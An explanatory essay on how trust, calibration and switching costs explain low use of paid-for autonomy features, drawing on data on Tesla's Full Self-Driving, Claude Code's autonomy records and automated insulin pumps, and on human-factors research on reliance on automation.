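# What low use of paid-for AI autonomy says about trust

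## What do trust, reliance and calibration mean?

An autonomy feature lets a system act for its user without approval of each step. Carmakers, software companies and makers of medical devices sell such features, and some of the people who have them leave them off. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nefs, 2022) describes a small study of 32 adults at an urban safety-net hospital. Their clinicians had prescribed an insulin pump whose main advance over an ordinary pump was that it could adjust its own doses, and 31% of the patients never switched that function on. Those who never did were disproportionately Black and Hispanic, though their insurance and education were similar to the other patients'.

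An owner may leave a paid-for feature unused for four reasons, only two of which involve distrust. The owner may be right to distrust the system because it would do the job worse than they do. The owner may also distrust it mistakenly, when it would do the job better. A third possibility is that the owner trusts the system enough to use it but leaves it off because of poor design, which can mean constant alarms, awkward set-up or the tedium of watching it work. Finally, the purchase may have had little to do with expected use, as when the feature comes in a bundle or the buyer wants the option for later.

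The hours people keep the autonomy on and off could be the same in all four cases. The difference still matters, because a maker who mistakes justified distrust for unjustified distrust will try to persuade people to use something that serves them badly.

Much of the evidence comes from three kinds of product. The first is supervised driving systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches the road. The engineering body SAE classes them as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation, which means the driver stays responsible throughout. The best known is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla offers by subscription. Tesla says in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

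Coding agents use language models to write software by editing files and running commands. Their permission settings determine which of those actions need the user's approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can approve actions one by one or choose auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action instead.

Automated insulin systems combine a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that calculates doses in real time. *Increasing Insulin Pump Use in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the American Diabetes Association prefers them to other ways of delivering insulin for type 1 diabetes. In closed-loop mode, the pump makes the algorithm's adjustments automatically, though users of the early "hybrid" versions still had to enter doses for meals.

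### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has terms for sorting such cases. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) divides the ways people deal with automation into four categories. *Use* is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to fail to monitor it or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever tasks were not automated.

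*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, describes well-known industrial cases of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system by letting it carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their benefits.

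The definition of use covers only voluntary use, which means the person could decline without penalty, no employer orders it and no seller rewards it. Some driving with FSD is not voluntary in this sense. Under the scheme in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*, customers of Tesla's insurance arm who have FSD pay a lower premium the more they drive with it engaged. Driving with FSD to get the discount is weaker evidence of the driver's opinion of the system than use without that incentive.

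The term "disuse" also implies a judgement. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, note that researchers commonly reserve it for cases in which using the automation would have benefited performance and safety. They add that switching the automation off may also prevent an accident. Evidence that a feature was off is therefore not enough to establish disuse, which also requires knowing how the system would have performed had it been on and how the person did without it.

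The categories are connected, because abuse by a designer can produce disuse by an operator. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. For example, a detector might catch every hazard but also go off on 1% of safe readings. If a hazard is present in one reading out of 1,000, about ten false alarms will sound for every true one. An operator who silences that alarm has neglected the automation, but much of the fault lies with whoever chose the setting. This is the classic form of the poor-design explanation.

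### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act.

The most widely cited definition at the time was a different one, from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Some writers go further and treat trust as the act itself, or as the vulnerable position the act puts a person in. The choice of definition matters for idle features because if trust were a behaviour, low use would be low trust by definition, and there would be no need to investigate whether the two are linked.

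Lee and See avoid this by borrowing a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person first forms beliefs about the system from what they have heard, seen and experienced of it. From these beliefs they form an attitude, an evaluation that includes feeling, and trust is an attitude in this sense. The attitude contributes to an intention to rely on the system or not, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Something other than trust can intervene at each of these later steps, so Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

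Trust is only one of the attitudes that affect whether an operator intends to rely on a machine. Self-confidence is the best studied of the others. Operators who think highly of their own skill and poorly of the machine's tend to choose manual control, while those who doubt themselves tend to hand over. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Workload, perceived risk and curiosity also affect the intention to rely. Curiosity matters because operators sometimes accept worse results for a while to learn how a system behaves.

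Practical obstacles can keep an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it from doing so. The operator may not have time to engage it, may configure it wrongly, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 Tesla users about why they switched off FSD's test version or the simpler Autopilot. Many of the reasons concerned trust, such as expecting the system to fail or having watched it steer erratically. But drivers also switched it off because the trip was too short, they were in a hurry, a passenger disliked the sensation, or they enjoyed driving. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of the sample were men, so the interviews are a better guide to the range of reasons than to how common each one is. Distrust also doesn't seem to explain why Scott Jamieson, a Cybertruck owner in Massachusetts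 quoted by Torque News, uses FSD only occasionally. He says he loves it but also loves to drive, and he was puzzled by other owners who reported using it for 95 to 100% of their miles.

A person can also leave a feature off without having any attitude towards it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists, among the causes of disuse, failing to recognise that a task can be done either manually or with automation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a similar explanation in July 2025. He said that about half of the owners who could use FSD had never tried it, and that most people do not know it exists (*Earnings call transcript*, 2025). Musk has an interest in blaming ignorance rather than the product, and his figure is not limited to owners who had paid for FSD. But if an owner does not know FSD exists, their non-use is not evidence of trust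 or distrust.

High use doesn't prove high trust in the system as a whole, either. Lee and See report that people will rely on automation they know to be faulty, as long as they understand the fault and can work around it.

Reliance also affects trust. People learn what automation can do mostly by watching it, and when automation carries out actions, as a pump controller does, they can only watch it while it is on. An owner who starts with slightly too little trust may never turn the feature on and so never see anything to change that first impression, while someone with a little more trust tries it, sees it work and comes to trust it more. Lee and See think this loop helps explain why people differ so widely in how much they rely on the same machine. Supervised driving and closed-loop dosing both fit this pattern. A coding agent that asks for approval is a partial exception, because the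 user sees each proposed action before it happens.

Even when people do watch, trust takes time to change. In experiments by Lee and Moray, the effect of a fault on operators' trust faded exponentially, following a first-order differential equation. If *τ* is the time constant, the share of the effect remaining after time *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), or about 37% after one time constant and 14% after two. Their time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. If a product changes by software update, an owner's trust may therefore still reflect the version before last.

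### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whether a person's level of trust is right depends on what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, and they call it calibrated. Above the diagonal, trust exceeds capability. This is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. Below the diagonal, trust falls short of capability, which leads to disuse.

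Lee and See call the region below the diagonal "distrust". *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses both that word and "undertrust". Undertrust is the clearer term, because in ordinary speech distrust includes suspicion that is fully deserved. Deserved distrust sits on the diagonal, in the corner where capability and trust are both low, and only mistaken distrust counts as undertrust. Poor design and purchases made for other reasons have no fixed place on the graph, since they can keep a feature switched off at any level of trust.

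Calibration describes how closely trust matches capability. Resolution describes how much trust varies with capability, and it is poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. Trust can be good on one measure and poor on the other. Suppose a driving system completes 95 of 100 motorway trips without help, 70 of 100 city trips and 30 of 100 trips in snow. Three drivers estimate how many of each it will complete, and their estimates stand in for their trust.

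| | Motorway | City | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system completes | 95 | 70 | 30 |
| Ruth expects | 95 | 70 | 30 |
| Omar expects | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Pia expects | 75 | 50 | 10 |

Ruth's trust matches the system's performance in all three conditions. Omar's answer equals the system's average across the conditions, so he would appear perfectly calibrated in a survey that asked one general question, but he undertrusts the system on the motorway and badly overtrusts it in snow. Pia's trust is 20 points too low in every condition, but she distinguishes between the conditions just as well as Ruth does.

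If each of them switches the system on wherever they expect at least 60 successes, Ruth uses it on the motorway and in the city, Pia only on the motorway, and Omar everywhere, including in the snow. Omar uses it the most, although his trust varies least between conditions.

Specificity, the last of Lee and See's terms here, concerns what the trust attaches to. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts particular functions or modes to different degrees instead of holding one opinion of the whole machine. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Experienced users of automated insulin systems show some of both. Nefs finds that their trust depends heavily on context and is lowest around exercise and meals. Whether those doubts are well calibrated depends on how well the algorithm actually handles exercise and meals.

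Trust should match how reliable a system is, so maximum trust is not the goal. In interpreting scores on a trust questionnaire, Beltrão and colleagues treated the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign and put the desirable range at moderate to high. Even that range suits only systems that deserve it. If a system usually fails, a well-calibrated user has little trust in it and leaves it off.

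### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in automation. Performance is what the system does and has done. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it as they intended. People do not necessarily learn these in that order. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust on that basis, before they had any record of its performance. A buyer who has read the product page but never used the feature is in much the same position.

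In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, the extent to which one party's motives align with the other's. In 2004, Lee and See were cautious about applying this idea to machines, which they could then describe as having no intentions of their own, only those of their designers. The question has since become the research field of alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users and developers intend, including when nobody is checking. In Lee and See's scheme, people can work towards a judgement of alignment from experience, inferring process from the performance they observe and then purpose from what they understand of the process. A user who has only watched a system perform must therefore make two inferences to judge its alignment, and has only seen how it behaves when somebody is checking.

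## How much of the autonomy people pay for do they use?

Reports on the uptake of autonomy features use four measures and often switch between them. The attach rate is the share of buyers who also pay for the feature. Some reports count the people who have switched it on at least once. Share of use is the fraction of eligible miles, hours or tasks in which the feature is on. Depth is how long the system runs before a person steps in.

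A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose two carmakers, Alder and Birch, have 100 customers each, and every customer drives 1,000 miles a month on roads where the car could drive itself.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who pay for the feature (attach rate) | 75 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Payers who have ever switched it on | 45 of 75 | 10 of 10 |
| Payers' miles with the feature on (share of use) | 9,000 of 75,000 | 8,000 of 10,000 |
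| Average run before the driver steps in (depth) | 30 miles | 2 miles |

Alder can truthfully advertise that three-quarters of its customers pay for self-driving, and Birch can say that the customers who pay for it let the car do 80% of the driving, though they take over every two miles.

Share of use also depends on whose driving is counted in the total. Alder's 9,000 miles are 20% of the driving done by the 45 people who have ever tried the feature, 12% of that done by everyone who pays, and 9% of that done by all its customers. Birch's share among all customers is 8%, so someone who saw only the all-customer figures would conclude that the two products were doing about equally well.

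### Who pays for Full Self-Driving

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in October 2025 that the share paying for Full Self-Driving (FSD) was "still small, around 12% of our current fleet" (Bove, 2026, *Customers lament Tesla’s move toward monthly fees for self-driving cars*). A year later, Tesla announced that more than 75% of the new cars it delivered in North America between July and September 2026 included an FSD subscription. The figure for the previous quarter was 55% (Stumpf, *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*).

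Most of the gap between 12% and 75% comes from the denominator. Taneja's figure covers all the Teslas on the road, while the later one covers only new cars in one region. The share for the whole fleet has risen much more slowly. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists active FSD subscriptions and the number of vehicles the company has ever delivered, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, gives both numbers for the following quarter. Dividing subscriptions by deliveries reproduces Taneja's 12% and gives the share for later quarters.

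| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions (millions) | Vehicles delivered to date (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 | 8.9 | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | 9.7 | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 | 10.2 | 17% |

These ratios understate uptake among people who can choose FSD, because total deliveries include scrapped cars and cars in countries that have not approved it. The number of paying users has also grown quickly. Tesla had about 400,000 in 2021, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD全球付费用户达170万* (2026), which also reports that Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that the number had passed 1.7 million.

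The word "subscription" is misleading because Tesla's count combines monthly subscribers with everyone who bought FSD outright, and leaves out only free trials. This definition comes from Musk's 2025 pay award. Lambert points out that someone who bought FSD years ago, for as much as $15,000, stays in the count as long as the car is active, whether or not they use the feature.

Reports differ on how many people pay monthly. Lambert wrote in October 2026 that Tesla still did not give the number, while Stumpf reported the same day that monthly payers had just passed half of the total, which would be about 875,000 people. Earlier figures support Stumpf. Electrek reported that 70% of the 1.1 million customers at the end of 2025 had bought FSD outright, which leaves about 330,000 monthly subscribers. Tesla stopped selling FSD outright in most markets in February 2026, so nearly all of the 640,000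 customers added since the end of 2025 must pay monthly. That would put monthly payers at up to 970,000, or 56% of the total, and somewhat fewer if many people bought FSD just before the deadline.

The 75% figure is harder to interpret. Tesla has not defined it or published how long subscribers stay, though it says it will release retention figures later. Every new car also comes with a free month of FSD. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, says that people are signing up despite the free month. But someone who subscribes around the day of delivery has hardly driven the car, and the attach rate would be the same if half of those buyers cancelled by the spring.

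Comparisons with other carmakers have a similar problem. General Motors sells Super Cruise, a hands-free system for designated highways, with a three-year trial before a $25 monthly fee begins. In late 2025, according to Bove, the company projected 600,000 active users. Comparing that number with Tesla's would require knowing how many of those users were still in the trial.

In 2024, a free month of FSD persuaded very few Tesla owners to pay for it. *Tesla FSD Trial Convinced Just 2% Of Users To Pay For It* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that the data firm YipitData tracked nearly 3,500 owners who had the trial, and that about 50 of them went on to buy FSD or subscribe. It is unclear how well these owners represented the roughly 1.8 million Tesla users in North America. They were also trying version 12.3, which is much older than the current release. The purchase rate is also not a direct measure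 of use, since an owner could have had FSD on all month and still decided it was not worth $99.

It is unknown how many people who paid for FSD have ever switched it on. The closest Tesla has come to an answer is Musk's estimate that about half of all eligible owners had never tried it.

### How many miles the car drives itself

Tesla has not published the share of miles that its paying customers drive with FSD on, though it could easily do so. To set premiums for its insurance customers, Tesla already divides each car's FSD miles by the car's total miles over the last 30 days. Since July 2026, owners have also been able to look up and share their own Self-Driving Stats, but the figures they choose to post are likely to be the impressive ones.

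The best public evidence is the mileage tables in Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier the company assembled to win approval for FSD in Europe. The tables divide the miles Teslas drove in North America by road type and by whether FSD or the driver was in control. FSD drove 1.9 billion of the 27.1 billion miles listed for 2025, or about 7%, up from about 2% in 2024. Its quarterly share rose from under 1% at the start of 2024 to about 8% in the third quarter of 2025.

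This is a share of the whole fleet's driving, like the 9% and 8% for Alder and Birch, so it combines people who never paid for FSD with those who use it every day. It is also too low, because the tables count FSD miles only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4. Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised* counts 4.25 billion FSD miles in 2025 across all cars and countries. Even if all the missing miles had been driven in North America, FSD's share there would have been only about 14%.

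Use varied with the type of road. From the same tables, FSD's share of miles in 2025 comes out as follows:

| Road type | FSD's share of miles |
|---|---|
| Highways | 9.5% |
| Arterial roads | 7.4% |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 4.8% |
| Local access roads | 2.8% |

Drivers may well be choosing the roads where they expect the system to do best. They may also feel that a short drive down a residential street is not worth switching it on for, and the tables do not show how much each reason matters. Use is growing faster on the smaller roads, though. FSD drove about six times as many miles on local access roads in 2025 as in 2024, compared with four times as many on highways. Tesla attributes this shift to a major software release at the end of 2024.

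Tesla had about a million paying FSD customers during 2025, so 4.25 billion miles comes to roughly 4,250 miles each, or 35% of the driving of someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. The true share is probably lower, because the total seems likely to include miles from free trials, whose drivers aren't among the million. The average also doesn't show how use is distributed, which matters a great deal for judging trust. Every customer could be using FSD for about a third of their driving, or a third of them could be using it constantly while the rest never use it.

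The average seems to be rising. According to Briefly, owners drove another billion FSD miles in the first 50 days of 2026. Divided among about 1.2 million paying customers, that is roughly 17 miles per person per day, up from about 12 in 2025. A burst of free trials could have caused part of the increase.

Nothing here supports the much higher numbers in headlines. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) bases its figure on one man, Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in the San Francisco area. He estimated that he relies on the system about 95% of the time, which is not the same as 95% of trips. There is no reason to doubt him or the owners on forums who report something similar, but people who use FSD that much are also more likely to talk about it, and someone who drives for a living has more to gain from it than most.

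### What Claude Code's records contain

One developer, Anthropic, has published better data on share of use and depth for coding agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The API records cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably join the separate actions into sessions.

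The study measured depth in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base between January and mid-February may have altered the mix of sessions, and that people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

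Turn length increased smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also growing more trusting or ambitious. It also acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of any of these. Faster models shorten turns by finishing the same job sooner, while harder tasks lengthen them.

The median turn lasts 45 seconds mainly because most turns contain little work or the agent needs something from the user, rather than because people closely control the agent. Users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten, and the agent ended the rest itself. In a sample of completed turns, Claude Code had most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%). On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification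 more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

In the study, more experienced users were more likely to turn on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

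Anthropic explains the two increases as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a proposal instead. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The reasons people gave for interrupting, as Claude classified them, fit this account fairly well. In 32% of interruptions, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the user stopped the agent because it was slow, had hung or was doing too much. But some interruptions weren't prompted by a fault, including the 7% in which the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

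The rise in auto-approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have wanted more autonomy from the start and only changed the setting later. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Selection is also a problem. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day and was an unusually committed user. If people who like to auto-approve are also more likely to keep using Claude Code, the auto-approval rate would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

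The study also covers Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the idea that people step in less when the system works better. Among the public, by contrast, interruptions rose with experience, though that figure is a rate per turn compared across users, while the staff figure is a count per session over time. Anthropic's employees are also not typical customers, and Claude itself judged whether their tasks had succeeded.

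Anthropic concludes from this that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That claim is separate from the usage records, which cover only one company's models over a few months. Most of the strongest findings come from a single product used overwhelmingly for software. Claude classified the tasks, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

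Use of coding agents has continued to grow. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That figure doesn't measure how many of those hours the agent worked without approval.

### Agents outside software

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of work, and it is harder to tell who chose to pay for autonomy. Employers usually buy office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot by the seat, so the attach rate reflects a manager's decision, while share of use depends on employees who may never have asked for the product. Seat sales therefore mean little without counts of how many people used the assistant over the same period and how many let it act rather than just draft or summarise. Consumer subscriptions have a similar problem when an agent is one feature among many, because someone who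 pays for a chatbot to get longer conversations has not really bought autonomy.

Anthropic's API records show part of what agents do in such settings. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Claude rated the autonomy of each action from 1, for following explicit instructions, to 10, for operating independently. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and monitoring email for urgent business messages averaged 7.5. Both scored below 2 on a similar scale of risk. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier and scored only 3.2 for autonomy. Some actions in the sample were both risky and highly autonomous, but the researchers suspect many of these were security tests.

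A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so these percentages are upper limits. But a customer's staff may have reviewed the results later without Anthropic being able to see it.

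These records may also reflect developers' choices rather than users'. A developer who builds a customer service agent decides how often it will consult a human, and the people who work with it or talk to it may have no say. The agent's autonomy score is therefore weak evidence of what its users think of it.

### Where low use is still the rule

Low use is still a fair description of the Tesla fleet as a whole. Most of the cars Tesla has delivered have no paid FSD, and people still did most of the driving in North America in 2025. It also describes new Claude Code users, who approve at least some actions by hand in about four out of five sessions.

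That description no longer fits how people buy FSD in North America, where most new owners now start with a subscription. It also doesn't fit experienced Claude Code users very well. They still approve some actions manually in more than half of their sessions, but they run the agent without approval about twice as often as beginners do.

Public totals suggest that people who pay for FSD use it for a substantial minority of their miles, perhaps a third in 2025 and more since then. Those totals don't show how use is spread among payers, so only Tesla can tell how many of the 1.74 million drive with FSD every day and how many have stopped using it altogether.

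## How much use would be right?

FSD accounted for 7% of Tesla miles in North America. Whether that is low depends on how many miles it would have been sensible to hand over, which mileage tables don't show. If the system made most trips more dangerous or more tiring, 7% would be too much. Calling use low therefore requires a benchmark based on the benefits and drawbacks of turning the feature on.

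### A rule for switching on

Suppose a person is deciding whether to hand one trip or task to an automated system. Doing so is worthwhile when

*B* − *S* − *K* − [*a*(1 − *q*) − *m*]*L* > 0

- *B* is the effort the person saves by not doing the work.
- *S* is the supervision cost, the attention and effort of watching the system.
- *K* is the cost of switching, which covers setting the system up and taking back control.
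- *a* is the chance that the automation fails, and *m* is the chance that the person fails when doing the work manually.
- *q* is the chance that a supervisor catches an automation failure in time to prevent harm.
- *L* is the loss if a failure does cause harm.

*B*, *S*, *K* and *L* must all be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. The part in square brackets is the extra risk of using the system. An automated trip ends in harm if the system fails and the supervisor misses the failure, which has probability *a*(1 − *q*). A manual trip ends in harm with probability *m*. If supervision makes the automated trip safer than the manual one, the bracket is negative, which favours switching the system on.

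Researchers have long compared *a* with *m*. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) predicted that people's use of an aid depends on the difference between its reliability and that of manual operation. But the more reliable option is not always the right one. A system that fails five times as often as a person is just as safe if its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, since *a*(1 − *q*) then equals *m*. A system that rarely fails may not be worth using if watching it takes more effort than it saves.

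For example, suppose *B* is 10, *S* is 6 and *K* is 2 on every trip. The expected extra loss (the bracket multiplied by *L*) is 0 on highways and 5 in cities.

| | Highway trip | City trip |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision costs 6 | 10 − 6 − 2 − 0 = +2 | 10 − 6 − 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Supervision costs 2 | 10 − 2 − 2 − 0 = +6 | 10 − 2 − 2 − 5 = +1 |

If highways make up 30% of the driving, the right share of use in the first row is 30%, so a driver who leaves the feature off the rest of the time is using it as much as they should. When the effort of supervision is only 2, using the feature on city trips becomes worthwhile too, and the right share rises to 100%, although the system fails as often as before. A carmaker that saw use climb from 30% to 100% might conclude that drivers trusted the car more, when they only found it less tiring to supervise.

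A carmaker can reduce the supervision cost, *S*, by removing needless alerts, but a driver can also reduce it by watching less, which lowers *q*. Suppose the extra loss of 5 in cities comes from *a* = 2%, *m* = 0.1%, *q* = 70% and *L* = 1,000. If the driver lowers *S* to 2 by looking away, and *q* drops to 50% as a result, the extra loss rises to 9 and the score for a city trip returns to −3.

The right share also varies between people and trips. On a highway trip half as long, *B* and *S* halve but *K* does not, so the score is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 and the driver gains nothing by switching the system on. The Tesla drivers who told Nordhoff and De Winter that they switched the automation off because a trip was too short may have been making this calculation informally. *B* is also smaller for someone who enjoys driving. If it is 7 instead of 10 and *S* is still 6, even a full-length highway trip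 scores −1 and the right share is zero.

The rule treats each trip separately, so it leaves out what a new owner learns by trying the system. That learning can justify a few trips with negative scores. The result also depends on whose losses *L* includes. Where the car is riskier than its driver, an owner who ignores the danger to pedestrians will use the system on more trips than one who counts it.

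### The autopilot nobody used as intended

The time and effort of switching an aid on and off can be enough to make leaving it off sensible. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction: Why an "Aid" Can (and Should) Go Unused* (Kirlik, 1991) examines why people flying a simulated helicopter had not used its autopilot as its designers expected. Kirlik (1993) presents the analysis as a journal article.

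In 30-minute missions, each operator flew a scout helicopter over a partly forested landscape, collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft for points. The operator also typed commands to direct four friendly helicopters. The scout coasted to a stop if nobody was flying it. An autopilot could keep it moving, but it used more fuel and flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed. The experimenters expected people to switch the autopilot on before typing and fly manually the rest of the time.

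None of the five people who flew alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two switched between modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

Kirlik's explanation starts with the time it took to engage the autopilot. The operator had to mark a destination on a map and press a button, which took 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and a delay could mean losing a friendly helicopter.

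To find the best strategy, Kirlik built a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action chosen. There were four states, because the autopilot could be on or off and typing could be required or not. In each state the operator chose between manual and automatic control. The autopilot earned 1 point per second. Manual flight earned *M* points per second, but nothing during typing. Setting up the autopilot earned nothing, and if a command was waiting, each second of set-up also incurred a penalty *P*. Typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them, and turning the autopilot off took 1 second.

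An operator who earns 1.4 points per second in manual flight, and flies manually throughout, earns at that rate for 40 of every 50 seconds, or 1.12 points per second overall. If the same operator uses the autopilot only while typing, each cycle earns 56 points from manual flight and 10 from automatic flight. If set-up takes 1 second, the cycle lasts 52 seconds and the average is 1.27 points per second. If set-up takes 8 seconds, about what Kirlik estimated for the real autopilot, and the operator loses 5 points for each second of delay, the loss is 40 points per cycle.

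| Strategy | Set-up 1 second, no delay penalty | Set-up 8 seconds, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot always on | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always manual | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only while typing | 1.27 | 0.44 |

The strategy the designers had in mind is the best of the three under the first set of conditions and by far the worst under the second. Kirlik found the same pattern across a wide range of values. Whenever the autopilot flew at least as well as the operator, the best strategy was to leave it on permanently. When the operator flew better and delays were very harmful, switching between modes was worthwhile only if set-up took about a second or less.

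Kirlik concluded that many of the operators may have been acting appropriately. The two who switched modes may have been as well, since they seemed to take manual control when they needed to position the helicopter more precisely than the map cursor allowed, though this was an informal observation of two people. Kirlik also could not measure the delay penalty precisely, and the model doesn't show whether each operator chose the better mode for their own flying skill. It does show that it can be right not to use a technically sound aid. It also shows that heavy use may have little to do with trust, since an operator might leave the autopilot on just to avoid setting it up again.

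### The right amount of use in the wrong places

A person can use a system the right amount and still get poor results by using it on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this problem separately from overuse and underuse.

The framework covers decisions in which a person makes a prediction, sees an AI's recommendation and then chooses between the two. The person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. Cases where the person and the AI agree don't count, because the final answer would be the same either way.

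Guo and colleagues compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows, in each case, how likely the AI and the person are to be right. They also calculate the best score this decision-maker could achieve while following the AI as often as the person did. The difference between the two ideal scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second ideal score and the person's score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Both losses are fractions of the most that choosing case by case could add to the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better overall.

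The same calculation works for the driving example. Out of 100 trips, 30 are on highways, where using the system scores +2 each, and 70 are in cities, where it scores −3 each. The ideal driver uses it on every highway trip and no city trips, for a score of 60. Always using it scores −150 and never using it scores 0, so choosing trip by trip gains 60 points over never using it.

| | Highway trips with the system on | City trips with the system on | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
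|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal driver | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Lena | 10 | 0 | 20 | 67% | 0% |
| Marc | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 83% |

Marc's share of use is exactly right and Lena's is a third of what it should be, yet Lena does better. Encouraging Lena to use the system more would help if she added highway trips. Marc needs to use it on different trips. His problem is resolution rather than how much he trusts the system overall.

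Many studies define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this confuses a bad decision with a bad outcome. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, and nothing distinguishes one case from another, the person should follow the AI every time, including when it turns out to be wrong.

Their reanalysis of three earlier experiments included a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice did not improve their results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on it too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it too much, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss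 came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so adjusting their general level of trust would hardly have helped.

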